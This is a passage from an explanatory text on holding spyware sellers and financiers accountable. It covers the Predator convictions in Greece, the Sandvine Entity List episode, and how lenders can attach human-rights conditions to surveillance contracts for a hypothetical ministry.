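In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four business executives over the illegal use of Predator spyware. ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* reports that one of them owned the Greek firm that had bought the spyware. A local intermediary can therefore be liable too. Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026) reports that the court sentenced each of them to 126 years and eight months but suspended the sentences pending an appeal. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, told The Record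 that such convictions expose executives to extradition and make banks avoid them. Courts in the invented ministry's country would be very unlikely to prosecute its contractor, so this risk falls mainly on foreign sellers.

Governments can also put pressure on less careful sellers. The US government put the Canadian company Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024 because of how customers used its products, and removed it later that year, as Lew and Urquidi recount in *Implementing Human Rights Due Diligence* (2024). Sellers can also agree to insist on the same terms, so that a ministry that one seller refuses has fewer alternatives.

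Lenders may have even more influence, because their conditions can apply whichever company wins the contract. The Guiding Principles ask states to encourage, and where appropriate require, human rights due diligence by their export credit agencies and development banks. China Eximbank specified the brand of camera, and a bank that can do that could also require a warrant number before each search.
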